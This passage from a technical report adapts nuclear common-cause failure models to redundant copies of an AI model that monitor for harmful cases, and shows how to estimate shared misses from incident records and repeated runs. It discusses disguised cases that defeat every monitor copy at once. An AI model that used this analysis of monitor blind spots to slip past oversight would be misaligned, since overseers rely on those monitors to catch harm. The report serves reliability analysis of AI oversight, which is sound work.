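and q = Q_I + sp + w. The model has four parameters, or three without lethal shocks, however large the group. An ordinary shock may disable one component or none. Rausand observes that some analysts call even those events common-cause failures, which is controversial but can be convenient.

Two of the earlier examples are special cases of this model. In one, a tenth of cases are hard, each copy misses half of those, and nothing else causes failures, so s is 0.1 and p is 0.5. In the other, every copy fails on one case in a hundred and there are no ordinary shocks, so w is 0.01.

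With this extra flexibility, the model has four parameters, which the three probabilities from a group of three copies cannot determine. For example, s = 0.01, p = 0.5, w = 0.00125 and Q_I = 0.04375 reproduce the three probabilities of the Greek-letter example exactly, but so does a version with no lethal shocks, in which s is 0.0084, p is two thirds and Q_I is 0.0444. The two versions give different results for larger groups. The chance that one shock fails ten copies is almost nine times as high in the version with lethal shocks.

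### Cases that differ in difficulty

Shock models divide cases into a few types, but difficulty is more likely to vary by degrees. In the beta-binomial model, every case has its own failure probability, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, and copies fail independently once the case is fixed. The probability that a particular set of k copies all miss a case is

[a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + k − 1)]

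For k = 1 this is the average miss rate, q = a/(a + b). The correlation between the failures of two copies given the same case, called the intraclass correlation, is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). Two copies therefore both miss a case with probability q² + ρq(1 − q). Like the beta factor model, this model has two parameters for a group of any size, but it allows any number of copies to fail.

If a = 0.65 and b = 12.35, then q = 0.05 and ρ = 0.071. A given pair of monitors then both miss 0.59% of cases, all three miss 0.10%, and at least two miss 1.56%.

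Nuclear engineers reached a similar model by thinking about physical strength. Mankamo (2017), in *Extended Common Load Model*, describes a group of components that face one common load on each demand, while each has its own resistance. A component fails if the load exceeds its resistance. Both quantities vary at random, and the probability that a particular set of m components all fail is

∫ f(x) F(x)ᵐ dx

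where f is the probability density of the load and F(x) is the probability that a component's resistance is below x. Once the load is known, the components fail independently with probability F(x). This is the same structure as the beta-binomial, with the load in the role of a case's difficulty and resistance in the role of a copy's luck in sampling. The models differ in how they describe the spread of difficulty. The beta-binomial gives the failure probability itself a Beta distribution, whereas the common load model gives load and resistance normal distributions.

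The original common load model has two parameters, the total failure probability and a correlation. It worked for small groups but did not match the observed pattern of multiple failures in large ones. The extended version has four parameters because it adds a second load distribution for rare extreme conditions, such as latent design faults or systematic maintenance errors.

Mankamo applies it to ten pilot valves at the Olkiluoto 1 and 2 reactors in Finland. Each valve fails on 4% of demands, close to the miss rate of the example monitors. Once one valve has failed, a second has a 20% chance of failing, and once nine have failed, the tenth has a 94% chance. All ten fail on about 0.1% of demands, and the extreme load accounts for 96% of that. The evidence for this last figure is thin, because the records covered 34 tests and demands and included a failure of all ten valves only as a possibility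 with a weight of 0.05.

A practical advantage of the common load model is that its parameters do not depend on how many components are in the group. Mankamo calls this subgroup invariance. The beta-binomial also has this property, but Greek letters and alpha factors do not. If an operator switches off one of the three monitors in the Greek-letter example, β falls from 0.1 for the trio to (0.00125 + 0.0025)/0.05 = 0.075 for the remaining pair, even though the copies have not changed. An analyst therefore cannot apply a β measured on five copies to a group of three without converting it.

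### How much the choice matters

To compare the models fairly, one can set them all to the same miss rate for a single monitor, 5%, and the same rate at which two particular monitors both miss a case, about 0.59%. The models then give identical predictions for everything that a test with pairs of copies could measure.

| Model | All three miss | At least two miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beta factor, β = 0.075 | 0.38% | 1.00% |
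| Greek letters, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 | 0.28% | 1.21% |
| Common load, correlation 0.24 | 0.11% | 1.54% |
| Beta-binomial, ρ = 0.071 | 0.10% | 1.56% |

The beta factor gives the highest rate of total failure, nearly four times that of the beta-binomial, but the lowest rate at which a majority fails. The probability that at least two of three copies miss equals three times the pair rate minus twice the rate at which all three miss, so when the pair rate is fixed, a higher rate of total failure means a lower rate of majority failure. The two models based on difficulty give nearly the same rates here. Alpha factors and the binomial failure rate model can both reproduce the Greek-letter row.

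A measured correlation between pairs therefore does not determine how well three monitors work. The analyst still has to choose a model, and the model that looks pessimistic for a 1-of-3 rule looks optimistic for a 2-of-3 rule.

| Model | Parameters for a group of n | Assumption about shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic parameter | n | A cause can hit any number of members, and only the number matters |
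| Beta factor | 2 | Every shared cause hits the whole group |
| Multiple Greek letter | n | As in the basic parameter model |
| Alpha factor | n | As in the basic parameter model |
| Binomial failure rate | 4, or 3 without lethal shocks | A shock hits each member with the same chance, or hits all |
| Beta-binomial | 2 | Members fail independently once the case is fixed |
| Common load | 2, or 4 if extended | As in the beta-binomial, with a different spread of difficulty |

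The NRC still considers the beta factor useful when data on common-cause failures are scarce or a simpler approach is enough. The models with n parameters require records of failures of every size, and large failures are the rarest.

### Which assumptions suit copies of a model

The symmetry assumption fits copies better than pumps, because three copies given the same prompt and case differ only in their random sampling. Their failures should therefore be independent once the case is fixed, and Bay and Yearick found that this was very nearly true of one model's repeated answers. The beta-binomial and common load models assume this independence. A faulty server or search tool that affects several copies at once violates it, unless the analyst counts the state of the server or tool as part of the case. The symmetry assumption also fits less well when the copies have different prompts or evidence.

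The nuclear models depend on failures being rare, so they fit AI monitors poorly. To estimate alpha factors, an analyst has to decide whether a double failure had one cause or was two separate failures that coincided. This distinction hardly matters for pumps that fail once in a thousand demands, because coincidences are so rare, but it matters a great deal for monitors that miss 5% of cases. In the Greek-letter example, about three in five of the cases that exactly two monitors miss are coincidences. An analyst who treated every multiple miss as a common-cause event would find a β of almost 0.1 even for three independent monitors, because when one misses a case, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one of the other two also misses it. Models based on difficulty avoid the problem because they don't require the analyst to decide which misses shared a cause.

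A single β for all cases is also doubtful, because β depends on the mix of cases as well as on the model. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are plain, and copies independently miss 2% of them. The other 10% are disguised. Each copy misses 32% of those, and half of these misses are on disguises that defeat every copy. The average miss rate is 5%, and β over the whole test is 0.32. If the share of disguised cases then rises from 10% to 30%, the miss rate of a single copy rises to 11%, and all three copies fail together on 5.0% of cases. Applying the old β to the new miss rate gives only 3.6%, because the true β is now 0.44.

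In nuclear risk analysis, the NRC warns that different causes of failure can lead to drastically different alpha factors, so an average over all causes may be far off for any one of them. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines an approach that builds failure causes into the parameters, but a lack of data has limited its use. Bäckström and colleagues consider the cause codes in the American database too coarse for estimating the parameters, and the NRC finds that the recorded categories often do not match the kinds of deficiency its inspectors assess. Developers of AI models are better placed than nuclear analysts because they can label test cases by type before running them and estimate separate parameters for each type.

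The weak point of the beta-binomial is the shape of the Beta distribution, which has a peak at cases that every copy misses only if b is below 1. With an average miss rate of 5%, that requires ρ to be above about 0.49. At lower correlations, the beta-binomial treats such cases as extremely rare, so it would fail to account for a small set of disguises that no copy can ever recognise. The resulting error is moderate for three copies but grows quickly with the size of the group.

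Adding a share of cases that defeat every copy, as Mankamo's extreme load and the lethal shocks do, fixes this with one more parameter. If that share is 0.24% and the remaining cases follow a beta-binomial with an average miss rate of 4.8% and ρ = 0.027, the results match the Greek-letter row of the comparison. For identical monitors on the same cases, this three-parameter mixture seems the best starting point, with the plain beta factor as a fallback when there are too few data and the rule is 1-of-3. Three copies per case are just enough to determine the mixture's parameters, so an analyst would need to run at least four to test whether it fits.

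## Estimating the parameters from failure records

Nuclear analysts estimate these parameters from failures in service or during routine tests. They collect the events, score each by how many components it disabled, convert the scores to a common group size, count them, and combine the counts with a prior estimate. The failure record can be short. For American emergency diesel generators, *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists only six common-cause events, dated 2008 to 2015.

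### Scoring uncertain events

The NRC's guide to its database describes how staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' failure reports for events that may have had a shared cause. They then score each component in the group 1 if it failed, 0 if it was sound, and a value in between, such as 0.1, if it was impaired. They also score how likely it is that the components shared a cause and that the failures happened close enough together in time. All six diesel events got the highest score on both.

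In the 2008 event, poor maintenance affected a group of five generators. One failed, and the other four each scored 0.1. Analysts turn such scores into an impact vector, a list of weights for one failure, two failures and so on. Treating each 0.1 as an independent chance of failure gives weights of 0.656 for one failure, 0.292 for two, 0.049 for three, 0.004 for four and 0.0001 for all five.

Independence is an odd assumption for generators with the same maintenance problem. If the four impaired ones would have failed or survived together, the weights would be 0.9 for one failure and 0.1 for all five. That makes the weight on all five failing a thousand times larger than it is under independence. Assuming that they fail or survive together is often more natural for copies of a model too. If one copy follows a malicious instruction and four others come close to following it before refusing,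 all five probably have the same weakness.

### Converting events to one group size

Reactors have different numbers of generators, so analysts convert every event to the group size they want to model. Converting to a smaller group is simple arithmetic. In a 2014 event, two generators out of three failed. A random pair from those three would include both failed generators one time in three and only one of them two times in three. For a group of two, the event therefore counts as a third of a double failure and two thirds of a single one. The 2008 event, scored with independent chances, counts as 0.046 of a double failure and 0.468 of a single one. The remaining weight is the chance that neither generator in a random pair failed, so it isn't counted as a failure.

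Converting a failure record to a larger group requires a judgement about components that did not exist, because the record cannot show whether they would also have failed. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, say that analysts must assess whether the event was a lethal shock. If all three members of a group failed and the shock was lethal, a group of five would have lost all five. If instead each of the two extra components had an even chance of surviving, the event counts as a quarter of a fivefold failure.

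### Counting

For a group of two, the three events in which generators stopped running add up to 1.38 double failures and 1.13 single ones. Plants also recorded about 178 independent failures. The alpha factor α₂ is 1.38 divided by the total of 180.1, or 0.77%.

Suppose the group has 12 components, and the records contain 100 single failures, 4 double failures, 2 triple failures and 1 failure of four or more components. Dividing each count by the total of 107 gives alpha factors of 0.935, 0.037, 0.019 and 0.009.

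The last figure, 1/107, depends on a single event. With one event in 107, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 0.02% to 5%. The estimate of β also depends on how many components that event disabled. If it disabled four, the records contain no failure of the whole group, and the estimated β is zero. If it disabled all 12, it accounts for 12 of the 126 component failures, and the estimated β is 0.095. An analyst of AI fleets would have the same difficulty because the most important failures have the fewest records.

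### How testing affects the counts

Staggered tests overstate the share of joint failures. A failure of k components can come to light in k different tests and a single failure in only one, so the records make joint failures look k times as common, relative to single ones, as simultaneous tests would. With nₖ as the number of recorded events in which k components failed, the alpha factors for simultaneous demands are

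αₖ = nₖ / Σⱼ nⱼ, if the records come from simultaneous tests

αₖ = (nₖ/k) / Σⱼ (nⱼ/j), if they come from staggered tests

Either set then goes into the formula for Qₖ under simultaneous demands. An analyst can instead leave the staggered counts uncorrected and use the formula for staggered tests. Both methods give the same answer, as long as the analyst does not combine the counts from one with the formula from the other.

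For a pair of diesel generators, the records of failures to start include one double failure among 146.4 weighted events, and a single generator fails to start 2.22 times in a thousand demands. The probability that a shared cause keeps both from starting is 30 in a million if the records came from simultaneous tests and 15 in a million if they came from staggered tests. The lower figure is probably right. Degonish explains that plants' operating rules require them to check the other generator within 24 hours of finding one inoperable, so it is reasonable to treat these tests as staggered with follow-up. For many other components, the test scheme is unclear from the American records.

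The formulas are easy to misapply. Degonish's published probabilities for the simultaneous formula are half what the formula gives, apparently because the calculation omitted the factor k. As a result, the independent and shared parts add up to slightly less than the generator's total failure probability.

An operator who spot-checks one AI agent at a time, and examines the rest only after finding a fault, is also running a staggered test. Each check is 500 times as likely to find a fault that affects 500 agents as to find one confined to a particular agent. Dividing the count of faults that affect k agents by k corrects for this, but only if the operator examines the other agents. If the operator just repairs the faulty agent, one shared failure appears in the log as a series of single failures.

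### Adding a prior

With so few events, analysts combine the counts with a prior distribution, which expresses what they believed before seeing the data. For α₂ in a group of two, the generic American prior is a Beta distribution with parameters 0.469 and 22.4. Its mean is 2.05%, and it carries as much weight as about 23 recorded failure events, 0.469 of them double. To update the mean, the analyst adds the number of recorded double failures to 0.469 and divides by 22.9 plus the total number of failure events.

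| Diesel generators fail | Double failures | All failure events | α₂ from counts alone | α₂ with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To start | 1 | 146.4 | 0.68% | 0.87% |
| To take up load | 0.17 | 174.7 | 0.10% | 0.32% |
| To keep running | 1.38 | 180.1 | 0.77% | 0.91% |

In the middle row, the prior adds nearly three times as much to the count of double failures as the records do, and it more than triples the estimate. The prior comes from failures of many component types between 1997 and 2015. All six diesel events fall within those years, so some may have been counted twice.

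A prior keeps the estimate of α₂ above zero when the records happen to contain no double failures. If the true α₂ is 1%, a set of 100 failures has a 37% chance of including no double failures, and the counts alone then give an estimate of zero. With the generic prior, the estimate in that case is 0.38%, and over many sets of 100 failures the estimates average 1.2%. But a prior makes estimates cautious, meaning too high on average, only when the true value is below the prior's mean. If the true α₂ is 4%, the estimates average only 3.6%.

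Using a prior based on nuclear plant data would be a serious problem for AI monitors. Suppose an operator records ten failures in a pair of monitors, and both monitors failed in five of them. The counts alone give an estimate of 50% for the share of failures that involve both monitors, but the nuclear prior would lower it to 17%. Experience with pumps and valves is no reason to doubt that copies of a model often fail together, so an analyst would do better with a weak prior or one based on other AI models.

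### A shrinking record

The American data are becoming scarcer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, give these counts for the country's nuclear plants:

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Events in which the whole group failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
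| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 (four years) | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The annual number of events fell about tenfold, and so did the number of complete failures. Plants are unlikely to overlook the failure of a whole group, so the decline is probably not just due to plants recording fewer minor cases. The decline is good for safety but makes estimation harder. The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory update their estimates every five years from the latest 15 years of data, and Ma and colleagues suggest that the two organizations may need a new method to keep the results meaningful.

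Analysts can compensate for scarce data by pooling different types of equipment, but the types differ considerably. When researchers at the laboratory built separate priors for five component types, the average alpha factors for pumps and generators were 40% to 70% below the generic prior. Those for valves were 20% to 100% above it, and those for strainers, which filter debris from cooling water, were two to three times higher. The gaps usually narrowed once they added each type's failure records. Ma and colleagues report agreement on replacing the generic estimates with the component-specific ones.

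Alpha factors also differ by cause. A causal alpha factor is calculated within one class of causes, so α₂ for design is the share of design-related failures that involve exactly two components. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 1.07% over all causes, but 1.52% for design, 1.94% for human error and 3.47% for the environment. The overall figure can be lower than all three because it weights each class by its number of failures and includes wear and other internal faults, which seldom affect more than one component.

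These finer estimates depend on how analysts assign causes. Wishart and colleagues discuss a pump that fails in high humidity after maintenance staff left its control cabinet unsealed and a steam pipe leaked. Analysts can enter only one cause in the database. Some events also have conflicting records. For one event, the group record lists a construction error, while the records of the individual failures list an inadequate procedure.

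Investigating some failures more thoroughly than others can distort the results. Among failures of unknown cause, the American data include two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures, which makes unknown causes look unusually unlikely to produce shared failures. Wishart and colleagues think this more likely reflects how the failures were coded, perhaps because analysts spend longer looking for the cause of a shared failure. AI developers could distort their own data in the same way by investigating large incidents closely and leaving single errors unexplained.

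Dividing the data so finely also leaves very little in each class. Wishart and colleagues measure uncertainty with the error factor, which is in effect the ratio of a high estimate to the middle one. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% are above 10,000. They recommend dropping every estimate with an error factor above 20 from the published data and asking experts instead.

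For an AI fleet, this is a reason to start with few cause categories and to record several causes per event so that analysts can regroup them later. Test cases are different because a developer can generate as many as it needs for each category.

### Pooling data between countries

Nuclear regulators also pool their records through the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE), which several countries set up in 1994. It has operated within the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency since 1997, and its nine current members run 202 reactors, about 48% of the world's total. Chatri and colleagues count 2,197 events in 209,430 group-years, or about one event per 100 group-years, where a group-year is one group of components observed for one year.

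In four fifths of these events, at most one component failed completely and the others were only impaired. At least two but not all components failed in 267 events, and all of them failed in 173, or about once in 1,200 group-years. Event rates vary widely by component. Diesel generators had an event about once in 18 group-years, and centrifugal pumps had one about once in 87.

The database contains two kinds of record. An event record describes what happened, how badly it affected each component, the cause, the coupling factor and how staff detected the problem. A population record describes a group of components, whether or not anything went wrong with it, and includes its size, the manufacturer, the observation period, the number of independent failures and whether tests were staggered. Without the population records, analysts would not know how many opportunities for failure there were.

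A country gets access to the data on a component type for the years in which it has submitted its own complete data. A country with two reactors and no events can therefore qualify as easily as one with fifty reactors. This reduces the incentive to withhold embarrassing failures, and only member organisations can see the database.

In the pooled data, complete failures resulted mainly from human actions in design and operation rather than from manufacturing defects. A separate review selected 142 events with signs of poor safety culture, and the recorded cause of about 77% of them was staff actions or inadequate procedures. Staff usually follow the same procedure for every component in a group, so an error in the procedure affects them all. Chatri and colleagues suggest having different people test and maintain redundant components.

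Pooling also has limits, because some countries require plants to report minor impairments that others ignore, and because designs and maintenance differ. In trial estimates for diesel generators and centrifugal pumps, the project's analysts had to discard some groups and events, and they found significant differences between groups in some data sets. Their estimates were still close to other published values.

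### Estimates without failure data

An analyst with no relevant records can begin with a screening value, a deliberately high guess. If the system looks safe even with that value, the analyst doesn't need a better estimate. For pumps, a β of 0.1 would be cautious in many cases. The generic prior's α₂ of 2.05%, for instance, corresponds to a β of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the test scheme.

For identical monitors, 0.1 is not a cautious screening value, because β can be as high as 1 and an operator who has not measured it cannot rule that out. The only safe value is therefore 1, which assumes the extra copies add no protection. In the example with a 5% miss rate, three monitors would then count as one, and the operator would have to decide whether missing 5% of harmful cases was acceptable.

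Checklists such as the one in IEC 61508 are meant to give a more specific estimate than a single guess. The American data allow a rough check of the IEC checklist's range, which ends at 0.10. The average α₂ is well within that range. But for failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris drawn into a water intake, Wishart and colleagues report an α₂ of 0.219, which means a β of at least 0.22. They argue that analysts should leave such events out of these parameters and treat them as direct consequences of the storm or blockage, much as they treat the effects of a fire. On that view, the range might still be adequate for the failures it is meant to cover.

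This comparison tests only the range, not whether systems with worse scores have more shared failures. To test the scoring, researchers would have to score many systems in advance and then wait for failures. They would need about 150 failures to distinguish a true share of 10% from one of 5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The diesel data contain about that many for each type of failure, but they cover every American plant over roughly 15 years, so no single operator could check its own score this way.

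A checklist for copies of a model could cover their coupling factors, such as prompts and tools. To convert the answers into a value of β, analysts would need measured failure rates from many deployments with different answers.

### A failure record for AI fleets

The ICDE's two kinds of record suggest what a similar database for AI fleets would need.

| Nuclear record | Equivalent for a fleet |
|---|---|
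| Size and type of the group | Copies exposed, with their weights, prompts, tools and servers |
| State of each component | Copies that failed, and copies whose work got worse |
| Observation time | Dates, and the number of demands served |
| Independent failures | Errors confined to one copy |
| Test scheme | Whether reviewers checked all the copies or only a sample |
| Cause and coupling factor | The same, with room for several causes |

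Analysts can calculate alpha factors from failure counts alone, but they need the number of demands to estimate q and convert the alpha factors into probabilities. For a monitor, the demands are the harmful cases, which can pass unnoticed. Operators can count all requests, but they need planted test cases or a careful review of a random sample to estimate how many were harmful.

Developers' accounts of incidents provide parts of such a record. For instance, Anthropic published the share of requests that its routing error affected, and Waymo published the number of dark traffic signals its cars crossed during the blackout. Estimating an alpha factor from either figure also requires a count of the single failures over the same period.

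Public collections of AI incidents that rely on news reports cannot replace a population record, because journalists hear mostly about large or striking failures and rarely learn how many copies were running or how many worked correctly. An alpha factor calculated from such reports would greatly exaggerate the share of large failures. Analysts could still use the reports to list causes and coupling factors.

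AI companies can fill in the missing fields more easily than nuclear plants can, because their servers can log which version of the model, prompt and software handled each request. Persuading competitors to share the results is harder. The ICDE's rule of complete data in exchange for access might work for AI companies too, but its process would be too slow, because a developer may replace a model several times before a report comes out. Chatri and colleagues report that the project needs up to two years to agree on guidelines for a component type and begin exchanging data, and then two to four years to publish a report.

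### What zero fleet-wide failures can support

Suppose an operator has run one fleet for a year without a fleet-wide failure. If such failures arrive randomly at a constant rate of λ per year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. A year without a failure therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three a year.

Adding copies does not change this limit. A million copies that share a cause, observed for one year, provide one fleet-year of data, just as five generators in one engine room provide one group-year. It would take 300 fleet-years to show that fleet-wide failures happen less than once in a hundred years. Pooling 20 models would reduce that to 15 years, but only if the models failed independently, and some probably run on the same servers.

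A better approach is to count whatever exposes the fleet to a particular cause. Several of the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic began with an update, so the number of updates is more informative than the number of months for those failures.

| Record with no failure | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| One fleet for one year | 3 fleet-wide failures a year |
| Ten separate fleets for three years | 0.1 a year per fleet |
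| 30 updates | 10% per update |
| 10,000 harmful cases, each given to all three monitors | 0.03% of cases missed by all three |

The last limit is by far the tightest, because an experimenter can produce 10,000 test cases in much less time than it takes to make 30 updates. It applies only to failures on a shared case, and only for the mix of cases tested. The other three limits are valid only if someone would have noticed a failure. If operators detect only half of all fleet-wide failures, each of those three limits roughly doubles.

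## Estimating the parameters from repeated runs of one model

Failure records take years to build up, but an operator of AI monitors can produce failure data on purpose. The operator gives several copies of the model the same cases, with known right answers, and counts how many copies get each case wrong.

### Cases by runs

The results form a table with a row for each case and a column for each run, where a run is one copy's attempt at the case from a fresh context. A cell contains 1 if the copy failed and 0 if it did not. The runs are interchangeable, so each row can be reduced to its number of failures without losing information.

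Nuclear engineers call this non-staggered testing, because the whole group is tested on each occasion. The alpha factors therefore need no correction for staggered testing. Degonish notes that a plant's tests are never perfectly simultaneous, but that analysts accept them as a good substitute for a real demand on every component at once. Copies come closer to a simultaneous test because they all receive exactly the same text. The table also includes the cases that no copy failed, so it gives q as well.

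Each run has to be a separate request, because the copies would look perfectly correlated if a provider stored one answer and returned it five times. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of each problem in one batch and checked whether runs with neighbouring labels agreed unusually often. Among problems with mixed results, neighbouring runs agreed 49.7% of the time, slightly less than the 51.9% for other pairs. This check cannot detect a stored answer that comes back every time, so they suggest recording the time of each request or interleaving the requests.

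Repeated runs with one fixed prompt cannot show which failures come from the prompt's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that such repetition measures only sampling noise, because any error caused by the wording recurs in every run. Three monitors with the same prompt would also share that error in use, so the experiment still measures how often they would fail together. But an operator who wants to know whether different prompts would make the monitors fail together less often has to test several wordings, and three wordings are too few for a precise answer.

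### Estimating q and ρ

With M cases and N copies, let fᵢ be the share of copies that fail case i. The estimate of q is the average share:

q̂ = (1/M) Σᵢ fᵢ

To estimate ρ, the analyst has to separate real differences between cases from the luck of individual runs. Zhou and colleagues use moment estimators, which set the averages and variances in the data equal to those that the model predicts:

W = (1/M) Σᵢ [N/(N − 1)] fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)

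B = s² − W/N

ρ̂ = B/(B + W)

W is the variance between runs on the same case, which is half the rate at which two copies disagree. The sample variance of the shares fᵢ is s², and B is the part of s² that comes from differences between cases. The subtraction is needed because the shares vary by chance even when every case is equally hard. Without it, two runs per case would give a ρ of about one third for copies that failed independently.

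In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues estimate ρ without this subtraction. They ran GPT-4o with web search 64 times on each of the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks for AI agents. Their estimate of ρ was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with all 64. They attribute the drop to regression to the mean, but the missing subtraction alone would cause a drop at least that large.

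One run per case is enough to estimate q but not ρ. Two or three runs per case give a rough estimate of ρ. When Zhou and colleagues used two runs on half of their problems to predict ρ on the other half, the average error was 0.10 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08, because most of the error came from how the problems were split. Adding cases therefore usually helps more than adding runs, unless new cases are expensive. For a given budget, √(cW/B) runs per case give the most precise estimate of q, where c is the cost of a new case divided by the cost of a run. If a labelled harmful case costs as much as 100 runs and ρ is 0.74, this is about six runs per case.

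### The effective number of votes

Correlated copies carry less information than independent ones. The share of N copies that fail has the same variance as it would with this many independent copies:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula for the effective number of votes is the one survey statisticians use for people from one household, who tend to give similar answers. With ρ = 0.74, three copies count as 1.21 independent votes. Bay and Yearick emphasise that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.35 here, however many copies vote.

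Data from repeated runs agree with the formula. Zhou and colleagues ran each model 495 times under each prompt. Treating those runs as independent makes the confidence interval for a model's average score too narrow, by a factor of 1.99 according to the formula at the median ρ. When they resampled whole problems instead, the median factor was 2.05.

The effective number of votes describes how precisely a group of copies estimates a failure rate, but it is a poor guide to how often they all fail. In the earlier beta-binomial example with ρ = 0.071, all three monitors miss a case with probability 0.10%. The three monitors are worth about 2.6 votes, and using that number to calculate the probability as 0.05 to the power 2.6 gives about 0.04%, which is too low.

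### Repeated programming problems

Zhou and colleagues used the cases-by-runs design in the experiment described earlier, which tested 16 models on 99 programming problems. The automatic judge of LeetCode, a website for programming exercises, marked every program. The researchers left two models out of the pooled figures because those models' settings were not comparable with the rest. Across the other 14, the median ρ was 0.74 with a detailed prompt and 0.77 with a minimal one.

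The correlation is high because few problems were of middling difficulty for any given model. The share of problems on which all five runs agreed, about 80% on average, ranged from 65% for the least consistent model to 95% for the most consistent. Correlations also differed considerably between models, as these results with the detailed prompt show:

| Model | Share of runs failed | ρ | 95% interval for ρ |
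|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 0.66 | 0.47–0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19% | 0.59 | 0.44–0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 0.78 | 0.68–0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 65% | 0.95 | 0.90–0.99 |

The models that failed least had the lowest correlations, so the median may be too high for a strong model. But the intervals are wide even with 99 problems, and they are widest for the strong models because those have the fewest failures to estimate from.

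Zhou and colleagues also tested the beta-binomial model by fitting its two parameters on half of the problems and predicting results on the other half, across 50 random splits. On average, the predicted share of problems on which three runs would all fail was off by about one percentage point. That error is small for models that fail 13% to 69% of their runs, but it would be large for monitors that all miss only 1% of cases.

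### Differences between cases and dependence within them

A high ρ can arise because some cases are harder than others, or because runs on the same case have something else in common, such as a faulty server. Bay and Yearick separate the two with the formula

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w

where ρ_b is the correlation due to differences between problems and ρ_w is the dependence that remains within a problem. For ρ_b, they analysed public logs in which two of Meta's Llama 3 models had answered each of a set of mathematics problems up to 10,000 times. The estimates were between 0.41 and 0.61. At those values, thousands of answers to one problem tell an evaluator about as much about the model's average score as two independent answers would.

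The estimate of ρ_w comes from a log in which a small Llama 3.2 model answered 500 problems 256 times in each of five sessions. Its success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and ρ_w was about 0.0007. A low value is expected because the software draws each answer independently once the prompt is fixed. The result mainly rules out drift between sessions of one system that is working normally. A broken search tool could still produce a substantial ρ_w in deployment.

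Because the runs are independent, the share of votes for each answer approaches the model's probability of giving it, so a large vote settles on the model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. A large vote almost always picks the right answer if the errors are spread over six wrong answers at 10% each, but almost always picks a wrong answer if that answer alone has a probability of 45%. In the log of 500 problems, the right answer appeared at least once among the 256 attempts on 88% of the problems but was the most common answer on only 45%.

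More than half of those successes came from problems that the model got right less than half the time, because its errors were scattered over many answers. A monitor that can only answer "harmful" or "harmless" doesn't benefit from this, since all its errors on a case are the same answer. Only 20% of the problems in the log had a success rate above one half, which is lower than the 27% that a single attempt got right on average.

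### Repeated classifications

Monitoring is more like classification than like programming or mathematics. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez had seven open-weight models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, judge whether a response to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, one of which withheld the reference answer, for a total of 52,500 judgements.

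On the 150 items with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong responses, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent relation to model size. Under the standard prompt, the two highest values came from models with 1 billion and 26 billion parameters.

Zhang and Martinez calculated ρ separately for right and wrong responses, and an operator should likewise calculate it separately for harmful and harmless cases. Copies of a perfect monitor would all raise an alarm on every harmful case and on no harmless one, so on a mixed set their alarms would be perfectly correlated even though no copy ever failed.

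The main aim was to estimate error rates without knowing the right answers. A latent-class model does this by inferring each item's unknown true label from the pattern of votes. The usual version assumes that repeated judgements are independent once the label is fixed. When judgements are strongly correlated, most items get either no votes or all ten, and this version wrongly treats this unanimity as evidence of accuracy. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, none of its 95% intervals for the rate of accepting wrong responses contained the rate calculated from human labels.

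Zhang and Martinez replaced the assumption of independent judgements with a beta-binomial model, which adds ρ as a parameter. Its intervals contained the human-label rate in 19 of 21 combinations on the balanced items, but in only 12 of 21 on a harder set. A high ρ is one reason the model can fail. In simulations, they set the rates of accepting wrong responses and rejecting right ones to add up to 0.25. With ten judgements per item, the model underestimated this sum by 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and by 0.19 when ρ was 0.90. Twenty judgements per item did no better, because the additional judgements mostly repeat the first ones.

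The method also needs at least five judgements per item, because quite different judges can produce the same pattern of votes when there are only four. In one example, half of the responses are right, and the judge accepts 15% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones, with ρ = 0.5. The expected vote counts are identical if only a quarter of the responses are right and the judge accepts 38% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones, with ρ = 0.71.

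The estimates are least reliable when a judge accepts correct responses only slightly more often than wrong ones. When the gap between the two acceptance rates was below 0.2, the model separated correct from wrong responses poorly. In the seven combinations where the judge accepted wrong responses at least as often as correct ones, the model tended to rank wrong responses above correct ones. Unlabelled votes are not enough to identify which of two groups of responses is correct.

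An operator cannot safely estimate a monitor's miss rate from how often its copies agree on live traffic. The more consistent of two judges can be the less accurate one. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score on all three attempts for 97% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92%, but LLaMA's scores matched human ratings less well. If the test cases have known answers, the analyst can count failures directly, and two runs per case are enough to identify ρ.

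### Three monitors with a borrowed correlation

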